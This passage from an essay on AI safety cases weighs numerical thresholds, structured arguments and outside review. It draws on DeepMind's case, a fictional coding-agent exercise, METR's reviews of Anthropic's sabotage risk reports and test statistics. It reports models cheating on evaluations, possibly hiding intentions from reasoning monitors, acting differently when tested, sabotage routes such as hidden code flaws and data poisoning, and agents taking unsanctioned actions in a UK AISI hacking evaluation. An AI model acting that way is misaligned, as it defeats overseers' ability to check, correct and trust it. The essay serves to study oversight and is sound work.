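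The reviewers therefore wrote their own definition. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based these figures on New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, and on a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority.

One of the reviewers' own examples does not fit this definition. They challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited two software failures as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike losses are well above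 the $1 billion limit, but Knight Capital's are less than half of it. DeepMind could also reply that both failures were accidents, while its case is about deliberate sabotage, although the premise as worded covers both.

The term "Model X" raised a different problem, because it could mean the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers described a realistic system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model.

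"Deployment Y" was an internal deployment, which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or how anyone would oversee them. The missing account of oversight matters because a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it. The reviewers noted that DeepMind called its argument one from inability, but that its reliance on human oversight suggested an argument from control. If it was an argument from control, it did not specify the controls.

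According to the reviewers, DeepMind's safety case covered "immediate successors" to the model within four months, but this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They worried that the company would spend those months improving some of the abilities the case assumed were missing, because a model that understands its situation is also a more useful product. A new version could then invalidate the argument well before the four months were over.

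DeepMind listed defeaters to its own case but wrote that it still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that the company had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. They also judged that the test results only weakly supported the broader claims about the model.

The reviewers based these criticisms on standards suited to a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as research. They also cannot show that Assurance 2.0 uncovered the problems. Many of their concerns were already evident when each first read the case, before the structured analysis, though they had studied the method the week before. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work found problems more readily. Bloomfield, who helped to create Assurance 2.0, also helped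 to design the review, so it was not an independent test of the method.

### RobotCorp: defining harm for a coding agent

Vague terms in a developer's safety case also cause trouble for its customers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes an exercise about RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up programming with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the project, playing the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who makes the decision. They collected no evidence from a working agent.

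The team first considered reusing DeepMind's case, much as a manufacturer reuses the safety documents for a part it buys. They found that the earlier reviewers' figure of $1 billion was far more harm than many customers would accept. DeepMind had also relied on its internal oversight, which customers do not get with the model.

They therefore defined "unacceptable harm" as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, measured over the lifetime of products made with the agent. The top-level claim became that the agent had a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 of causing such harm over the next three months. They divided this probability among three sources of harm:

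1/20,000 for human malice + 1/40,000 for scheming + 1/40,000 for mistakes = 1/10,000

The team justified adding these figures with a side-claim that each route to harm belongs to exactly one source, and that a mixed case belongs to its main cause. They attached a defeater to the side-claim because nobody had yet tried the rule on mixed cases.

This definition would be much more useful to an assessor than "severe harm", but it still has weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as one of their defeaters. Read literally, the definition counts one death but not one serious injury. The three-month period also fits poorly with harm measured over a product's lifetime, because code written this month could injure someone in five years.

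The team also made their claim about control measurable. They had inherited DeepMind's assumption that oversight would work as well on an AI system as on human employees. No measurement could count against that assumption, so they replaced it with E, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company prevents or detects before they enter the product's code, while raising no more false alarms than its developers can tolerate.

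The team also specified an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It can read all the code and the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes, but it cannot alter the systems that check its work. They did not give E a value, although they expected one to follow from the probability allowed for scheming.

RobotCorp's take-down procedure resembles the halting requirement in the earlier example. If the company confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and removes the agent's contributions since the last verified version from every product build until someone has checked them again. This claim seemed strong until the team considered timing. They raised three defeaters:

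| Challenge to the take-down claim | The team's answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code could reach a product between detection and response | The company checks all code before merging it. If it detects a problem later, it also quarantines the agent's earlier work | Code that passes the checks stays in the build until the quarantine |
| The agent could become more capable during the three months | The claim covers a stated model version, supporting software and set of permissions. After any change, the agent may propose code but not merge it until it passes the evaluation again | The evaluation might miss a new capability |
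| Suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots already sold | Earlier checks and physical limits on the robots reduce the danger. A confirmed detection also leads to an audit and, if the audit fails, a recall or repair | Some harmful code may escape the checks, the audit and the physical limits |

To answer these challenges, the team had to specify what the company would do as well as what its words meant. For code already sold, they conceded that a take-down was necessary but not sufficient, and recorded the shortfall as a residual risk.

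They eventually changed the decision too. The manager would now decide whether to fund more work on the controls and the evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success because the analysis had improved both the system and the question. But the records that would support the new controls are all still "to be gathered". The exercise gives a detailed example of how to write a testable claim, but it doesn't show whether a real company could pass the tests.

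### The York researchers' criticism

Safety engineers have also criticised the way AI researchers write safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases but depart from established practice. AI researchers often justify their interest in safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but this justification fails if they leave out the methods those industries use.

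The York researchers object most strongly to the focus on deployment. In many AI safety case sketches, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. For the coding agent, the case would also have to cover why the company gave it access to particular servers and how staff will respond to newly discovered hazards.

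The York researchers also find that AI researchers define hazards inconsistently. Some count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while others include a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Using the example of a system that has learned the wrong goal, the York researchers ask whether this becomes a hazardous event when it could cost billions, when somebody could foresee deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who should decide.

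Another complaint is that one sketch rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. An assessor can confirm the test result but has no explanation of why it should rule out an attack. Assurance 2.0 would normally fill this gap with a substitution step that has its own justification.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan also reject a proposal by Clymer and colleagues for "concretising" safety arguments into hard standards, because they think safety cases should stay flexible enough to suit each system. A hard standard applies the same rule to many systems, whereas concretion, despite the similar name, makes a claim precise for one system. The same objection would apply to a regulator that set one numerical limit for every coding agent.

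Their worked example covers two hazardous events, a model that deceptively appears to be aligned and a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they argue from controls during development, during deployment and afterwards. The example covers more of a system's life than the sketches they criticise, but it is meant to show that developers have controlled the hazards "as thoroughly as possible", and assessors could disagree about what that phrase requires as easily as they could about "sufficient".

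Developers of general-purpose models have reason to write narrower cases, because they cannot describe every setting in which customers will use a model. Barrett and colleagues propose a division of labour that already exists in the car and railway industries. A component's supplier states the conditions under which its safety claims hold, and the company that installs the component shows that it meets those conditions. For example, the coding agent's supplier might state that its claims assume the agent has no internet access. The software company would then have to show that its servers block such access.

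### The evidence that safety cases work

A company could define every term and answer every defeater without making its product safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, although all three work on safety cases at York. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Accounts of large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Critics have proposed alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry, that might be a better use of the money. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works.

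Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues cite the official review that drew attention to this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. AI may make the problem worse, since companies can now generate documents that look coherent even if nobody there understands them, as Barrett and colleagues warn. Requiring many definitions and side-claims gives such a company more text to generate without understanding it.

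Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that most safety methods lack good evidence, because their effects are very hard to measure. Researchers have few public examples, companies often cannot share data, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice to compare methods. Weak evidence does not show that safety cases have no value. They think researchers should ask where and how safety cases do better than the alternatives.

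They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a hazard log and with the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would assess how well the engineers understood and controlled the hazards, then count software-caused safety events over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes little difference for wheel brakes but prevents accidents for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A coding agent is more like the unmanned aircraft, because engineers have less experience with it. But they suggest that too much formality might do harm by hiding uncertainties that are hard to express formally.

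This reply is a reason for companies not to abandon safety cases, but it doesn't show why they should prefer safety cases to fixed thresholds, because supporters of fixed thresholds can make the same excuse for missing evidence. The DeepMind review and the RobotCorp exercise don't provide such a reason either, because neither compared Assurance 2.0 with another method.

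## The view that independent reviewers should judge a standard stated in words

Fixed thresholds and structured arguments both require the company to define its terms before anyone judges the result. Supporters of a third view would leave "sufficient control" stated in words and focus on who judges whether the company has achieved it. For the coding agent, outside reviewers would read the company's evidence, question its staff, decide whether control is sufficient, and give their reasons. The requirement is then testable in the sense that these reviewers can find that the company hasn't met it.

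The strongest argument for this view is that nobody can measure how often the most important events happen. The company's agent exceeds its authority often enough for the company to calculate a rate, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe by sabotaging its developer's safety research, so the company cannot measure how often that happens. Sam Bowman of the AI developer Anthropic made a similar point in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. He said that in other fields the term "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods based on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have.

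A second argument is that companies can obey the letter of a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants over a company's misleading accounts. Eight expert witnesses had testified that the accounts followed accepted professional practice. The court treated their testimony as persuasive but not a complete defence, because the jury could still ask whether the accounts fairly presented the company's finances.

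Finally, a standard in words can cover cases that nobody foresaw. The coding agent's list of six consequential actions doesn't include weakening the automated checks on the company's code. A tester who applies the list therefore has to pass an agent that does this, but a reviewer who has to decide whether control is sufficient can fail it.

### What the law has learned about rules and standards

Legal scholars call the first kind of requirement a rule and the second a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by when somebody decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers chose the limit in advance and a court only has to establish the driver's speed. If the law instead bans driving at an "excessive" speed, it is a standard, because the court must also decide what speed is excessive.

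Kaplow's argument is mainly about the effort that rules and standards require. Writing a rule takes a lot of work, because lawmakers must decide the right answer for many situations beforehand. With a standard, much of the work comes later, because every driver has to guess what a court would think and every court has to decide afresh. Rules therefore suit behaviour that is frequent and uniform, while standards suit behaviour that is rare or varied. By this reasoning, the software company should have a rule for merging code, which its agent might do hundreds of times a day. A standard may be better for deciding whether to give a new and more capable agent access to the company's servers, because that question comes up less often and differs each time.

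British road law uses both numerical limits and a standard stated in words. Drivers must keep to speed limits, and they also commit an offence if their driving falls below what would be expected of a "competent and careful driver". To find out what that phrase requires, drivers can consult the many court decisions that have applied it and the Highway Code, breaches of which courts can take into account.

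The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the idea to software. Ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for the use of these vehicles to improve road safety. This comparison is stricter than one with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But there is no official count of the accidents that careful and competent drivers have, so testers cannot just compare two accident rates.

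UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, shows how testers can make part of such a phrase measurable. Its guidance models a competent and careful driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger. Testers can calculate which collisions that driver would avoid, for example when another car cuts in, and check whether the automated system avoids them too. The model makes the standard precise for a few motorway situations. It doesn't cover a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, so somebody still has to judge what a careful driver would do there.

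For AI agents, reviewers have a standard stated in words but almost no past decisions applying it. They cannot look up, for example, how earlier reviewers treated an agent that staff could stop in four minutes. The early reviews therefore matter both as verdicts on particular systems and as the first examples of what the standard means.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has provided most of those examples. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic called this sabotage risk and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

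The report gives no probability for this phrase. Anthropic did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to reach a consensus on one. Instead, the report explains what the verdict depends on:

- Opus 4 makes too many mistakes to carry out long, complicated plans reliably.
- It appears to have no consistent dangerous goals.
- It resembles earlier models, with which the company has more experience.
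- Monitoring and security measures, though incomplete, limit what it can do.

Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. Reviewers can use this warning to identify four things to investigate, but not to determine how much weaker any of the four could become before the risk was no longer "very low".

The report also examines nine pathways to catastrophe, such as inserting hidden flaws into code to help a future model or poisoning the data used to train one. Anthropic was least able to rule out that Opus 4 would sabotage the company by leaking its secrets, but considered that pathway the furthest from catastrophic harm.

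In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post announcing the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not call the report a safety case because that name might imply that the company had achieved a level of safety chosen in advance. They were instead describing the level of risk they thought existed. Reviewers of a control claim can find that such a description is inaccurate, but they cannot find that a system has failed unless somebody also decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy at the time did require the company to reduce the risks of more capable future models to "acceptable levels", but somebody would still have to judge which levels are acceptable.

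### How METR grades a report

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the pilot report. METR set out its method in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has kept it largely unchanged. It separates the report into its main claims and considers three questions about each:

- **Adequacy of information.** Has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily resolve an ambiguity by sharing more?
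- **Analytical rigour.** Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- **Agreement with the claim.** Do the reviewers think that the evidence, from the report or from elsewhere, strongly supports the claim?

The reviewers then list their objections and grade each one by its effect on the report's key conclusion:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
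| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant issue | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of it, but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

These grades determine a claim's marks for information and rigour. A claim with nothing worse than minor issues is "sufficient". A claim with a significant issue gets a middle mark, which METR called "non-critical" in 2025 and "significant issue(s)" from 2026. A critical issue means the reviewers significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Reviewers record their agreement separately, in terms such as "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain", so they can believe a claim while faulting the reasoning for it.

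For the pilot, METR saw the unredacted report and an internal review, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One assumption was that training had not taught the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, which overseers read for warning signs. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure to do so had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A fixed test would have caught this only if its designers had thought to check for it.

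### Three reviews, from October 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with 14 of the 16 claims it graded, and mostly agreed with the other two. One of these was the claim that Opus 4, "when taking on complex tasks", could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. METR objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex the tasks had to be. Anthropic had given two examples, sabotaging an experiment and launching an unauthorised copy of a model, but many tasks are simpler than these.

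METR rated the vague wording a minor issue, but it had wider effects. Recognising a test and behaving well during it might be simple enough for Opus 4 to do without visible reasoning. If so, the claim about complex tasks would not apply, and Anthropic would have less reason to trust its tests and monitoring. METR suggested stating the limit as a length of task. Anthropic might say, for instance, that the model cannot hide its reasoning during work that would take a skilled programmer an hour. This is close to a numerical threshold, and it came from reviewers whose job was to judge a standard stated in words.

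The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, because the model might recognise that a test was artificial and other tests had found misbehaviour that the assessment missed. For example, while measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it cautioned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

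METR also pointed out that Anthropic never specified, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before Anthropic concluded that it had dangerous goals. METR considered this a minor issue too, but it is more serious for anyone who wants a testable claim, because without such a threshold Anthropic can report each new example of misbehaviour and still reach the same verdict. METR found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

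One exchange shows how much judgement the reviewers had to use. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults. It would be hard to write a rule in advance for weighing one against the other.

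The third review concerned a different danger, a catastrophe caused by a model automating research and development in any field. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

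METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises the survey. The lowest probability that the 16 staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic contacted only the five who had initially given a higher answer, and four of them then gave the lower one. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". The survey's title and opening also told staff that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out a dangerous capability.

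METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. In the summary of the first version of METR (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

The final versions of the three reviews contain these results:

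| Review | Claims graded | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The reviews covered different claims, so the rows do not show a trend. The rows also include only the issues that remained after Anthropic had responded to earlier drafts. An earlier version of the October review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. METR recorded no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

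### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

In May, Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk was "very low", but Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions, and METR mainly on its own tests and the model's record in public use. A statistic that compared their verdicts would count this as complete agreement, even if it corrected for chance agreement.

The difference matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Nobody has a record of months of public use at that point, so METR's reasons could not have supported the decision to release Opus 4.6. The March review also depended partly on public use, as METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. The company therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who agreed about its last model would agree about a new, unreleased one.

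Suppose two assessors both decide that the software company has sufficient control over its coding agent. One thinks the shutdown tools work well, and the other thinks the agent is too incompetent to do much damage. If the company installs a more capable model, the first assessor can keep the same opinion, but the second has to reassess. Someone who saw only the two verdicts would not know that the upgrade had undermined one of them.

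Outside evidence also affects METR's grades, because they measure how far a fault threatens the conclusion. A reviewer who already has other grounds for believing the conclusion will treat the same fault as less serious. METR acknowledged in May that without the outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and might have graded some issues with the survey as critical if the answers had not been good enough.

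METR thought the conclusion of Anthropic's section on automated research was probably true, but did not think the section adequately supported it. The section would therefore have failed as a safety case. METR's separate columns for rigour and agreement can show this difference, but a board that reads only the final verdict will miss it. Reviewers could prevent the confusion by always giving two verdicts, one based only on what the developer submitted and one based on everything they know.

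### The difference between "low" and "very low"

For a while, the people using "low" and "very low" did not distinguish them carefully. In the October review, METR summarised the risk from Opus 4 as "low" and later called it "very low". Anthropic made a similar slip in its system card (a document describing a model and the company's tests of it) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The executive summary put the alignment risk at "low", while a later section put it at "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

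Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that Anthropic thought the risk had increased, but not whether it had increased by half or a hundredfold, because the company had not tied "very low" to a probability.

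Anthropic had already used "very low" for more than one level of risk. In its April 2026 risk update for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The question had also changed since the pilot report, which was about contributions to "catastrophic" outcomes. In the April update, Anthropic assessed whether the model posed "a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later significantly harmful outcomes". More outcomes are significantly harmful than catastrophic, so the two "very low" judgments do not cover the same set of events. Reviewers could also disagree about what "significant" or "significantly" means in each of its three uses in the later question.

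Levels stated in words are especially hard to use when an argument combines several of them. In the August report, Anthropic breaks the risk from misalignment into products of several factors and describes most of the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". Unlike with probabilities, there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low", so a reader can check whether each description seems reasonable but not whether together they justify the overall level.

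The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) addresses part of this problem by attaching probability ranges to its words. "Very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The scientists still use their judgement, but readers know roughly what they are claiming. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic's survey include an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%. Catastrophic risks would need much narrower ranges at the bottom of the scale. "Very low" could describe both a yearly probability of one in 100 and the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch, though the first is 100,000 times the second.

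Anthropic's change of rating is also evidence for stating the standard in words. The company responded to incidents without a prior rule that named them. Under fixed thresholds, it might have reported that every measured result was still within its limit. But the same flexibility would have allowed it to keep the rating at "very low", and an outsider would have had no stated limit to prove it wrong with.

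### Who reviews, and against what

This view depends on reviewers who are free to disagree. METR's reviews went further than most outside checks, but Anthropic kept considerable control over them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could block publication of the two 2026 reviews entirely. METR wants to limit that power to removing sensitive information. There is no sign that Anthropic used the agreement to soften a verdict. It published the October review unchanged, and the only edit it required in March made the description of one minor issue reveal less about how the company trains its models.

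Checking the company's answers was harder. For the pilot, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses to its checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR had to assume good faith on many points, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

Outside review is also optional. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an external review of the August report, in which the rating got worse, but had not done so. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI itself, instead of commenting on a developer's argument. All four companies chose to take part.

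A law could make audits compulsory, but it would also have to specify what auditors should judge. They could judge whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Auditors can check this fairly objectively, but the developer then writes the standard it has to meet. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored give little or no indication of what level of safeguards against loss of control would be enough, so a developer could pass such an audit without showing that it had sufficient control.

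Auditors could instead judge safety itself, as financial auditors judge a company's accounts. In Britain, financial auditors must say whether the accounts give a "true and fair view", a phrase as open as "sufficient control". They can apply it because they have detailed accounting standards, professional training and rules on independence, and can be sued if they are careless. An AI auditor asked to certify that control was "sufficient" would have far less to rely on, and a developer that disliked the answer could plausibly argue that another competent auditor would have given a different one.

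## How much a passed test can prove

Whoever sets the standard, part of the evidence for a control claim will come from tests, and a test covers a limited number of runs. Suppose the coding agent finishes 1,000 runs without breaching its written authorisation. Its true breach rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 2,000, because an agent with that rate would pass the same test about 61% of the time.

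To draw a conclusion from a clean record, statisticians ask how bad the agent could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing it. Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of a breach in every run, and nothing that happens in one run affects another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%:

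(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, for example, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this bound to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The company's acceptance criterion requires a rate below one breach in 10,000 runs, with 95% confidence. The exact formula gives 29,956 clean runs. For halting, the criterion requires success in at least 99% of drills, which takes 299 drills without a failure. The company can also allow a failure or two if it tests for longer:

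| Failures allowed | Test runs needed (limit of 1 in 10,000) | Halting drills needed (limit of 1 in 100) | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 628 | 97% |

As the last column shows, an agent ten times better than the criterion requires still has a 26% chance of failing the shortest test through bad luck. The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 29,956 runs, sees one breach and then extends the test to 47,400, an agent exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

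An agent that passes may still cause many breaches. At a rate of one breach in 10,000 runs, a million runs would contain about 100 breaches. If one breach in 1,000 causes serious harm, as the company estimated, the chance of at least one serious harm is roughly 10%. To have a 95% chance of no breach in a million runs, the agent would need a breach rate of about one in 20 million, and the company would need about 58 million runs without a breach to demonstrate that rate.

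### Counting runs and counting actions

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its evaluations of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse and given the agents internet access, so the figures do not describe the products customers use.

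Ten bad runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. At a true rate of 4.0%, ten or more bad runs would have a 2.5% chance, and at 14.6%, ten or fewer would have the same chance.

Counting actions instead of runs gives 19 in 122 runs, or 15.6 per 100 runs, but the actions were not independent. According to AISI, most of them came from one agent's sustained line of activity, so they provide much less information than 19 separate incidents would. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 9.4 to 24.3 per 100 runs, which excludes the rate of bad runs, 8.2 per 100.

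An assessor who wants to know how often runs go wrong should count runs. The number of improper actions measures how bad the failures were, since an agent that acts improperly ten times in one run may do more damage than one that does so once. A rate per action would also need a different denominator, the total number of actions, which includes thousands of ordinary commands.

The total for all runs combines seven models that behaved very differently. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine bad runs for Mythos 5:

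| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

A company choosing one of these models would learn little from the combined 8.2%. The five models with no bad runs are not clearly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because their intervals mostly overlap with its interval.

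Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents used material left behind by agents in earlier runs, and in some runs the same kind of mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task as intended. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Developers' reports can have the same problem with units. Kaur examines a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts the model gave at least one response worse than a standard refusal. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

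### When the runs are not independent

The zero-failure bound assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of a breach. In the coding agent's test, the outside tester picks tasks from the company's past work. If the company has only about 3,000 suitable tasks, the tester has to use each one about ten times to reach 29,956 runs. An agent that handles a task properly once will probably handle it properly again, so repeats add less information than new tasks would.

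Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a formula that Kaur applies to AI tests. If the runs fall into groups of *m* similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then *n* runs are worth about this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 29,956 clean runs count as about 15,800 independent runs, which supports a limit of roughly one in 5,300. If the ten runs of a task always give the same result, they count as about 3,000 and support a limit of only one in 1,000. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the zero-failure bound is an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

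The halting drills have a similar problem. To fit 299 drills into six months, the tester has to trigger more than 11 a week. Staff who respond to an alert nearly every shift will become fast at it, but their times may not predict how they would respond to a real alert after months without one. The criterion also covers every shift. If the night staff do a tenth of the drills, they do about 30, and 30 clean drills cannot exclude a failure rate of 9.5% on that shift.

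A new model must also be tested from the beginning unless the company can argue that the change does not affect breaches, and perhaps nobody understands the model well enough to make that argument. If the company updates the agent every month and tests each release from the beginning, it needs about 360,000 test runs a year, more than three times the 100,000 runs it expects to use for real work. It could update less often, accept a weaker limit for minor releases, or rely on other evidence. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a very long series of tests without a breach may not predict what they do in use.

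Finally, the mix of tasks can change. Suppose the agent commits a breach in one of every 500 tasks that involve customer data, and in no other tasks. If such tasks make up 1% of past work, its overall rate is one in 50,000, and it has a better than even chance of finishing the 29,956 runs without a breach. If they make up half of next year's work, the rate rises to one in 1,000, ten times the limit. Even when the test is run correctly, its bound applies only to the mix of tasks tested.

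### The most that a clean result can show

Testing at 95% confidence limits the chance that a bad agent passes to 5%. People often misread this as a 95% chance that a passing agent meets the limit, but that chance also depends on what share of the tested agents are bad. Suppose 1,000 agents take the test, of which 900 are bad, with breach rates exactly at the limit, and 100 never commit a breach. All 100 good agents would pass, along with about 45 of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the agents that passed would be bad.

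Kaur, writing in July 2026, builds this dependence on prior belief into a formula. An assessor begins with some odds that a system has a high failure rate instead of a lower, acceptable one. A clean test changes those odds by a factor equal to the chance of a clean result at the high rate, divided by the chance of one at the acceptable rate. For *n* independent trials, the factor is:

[(1 − high rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

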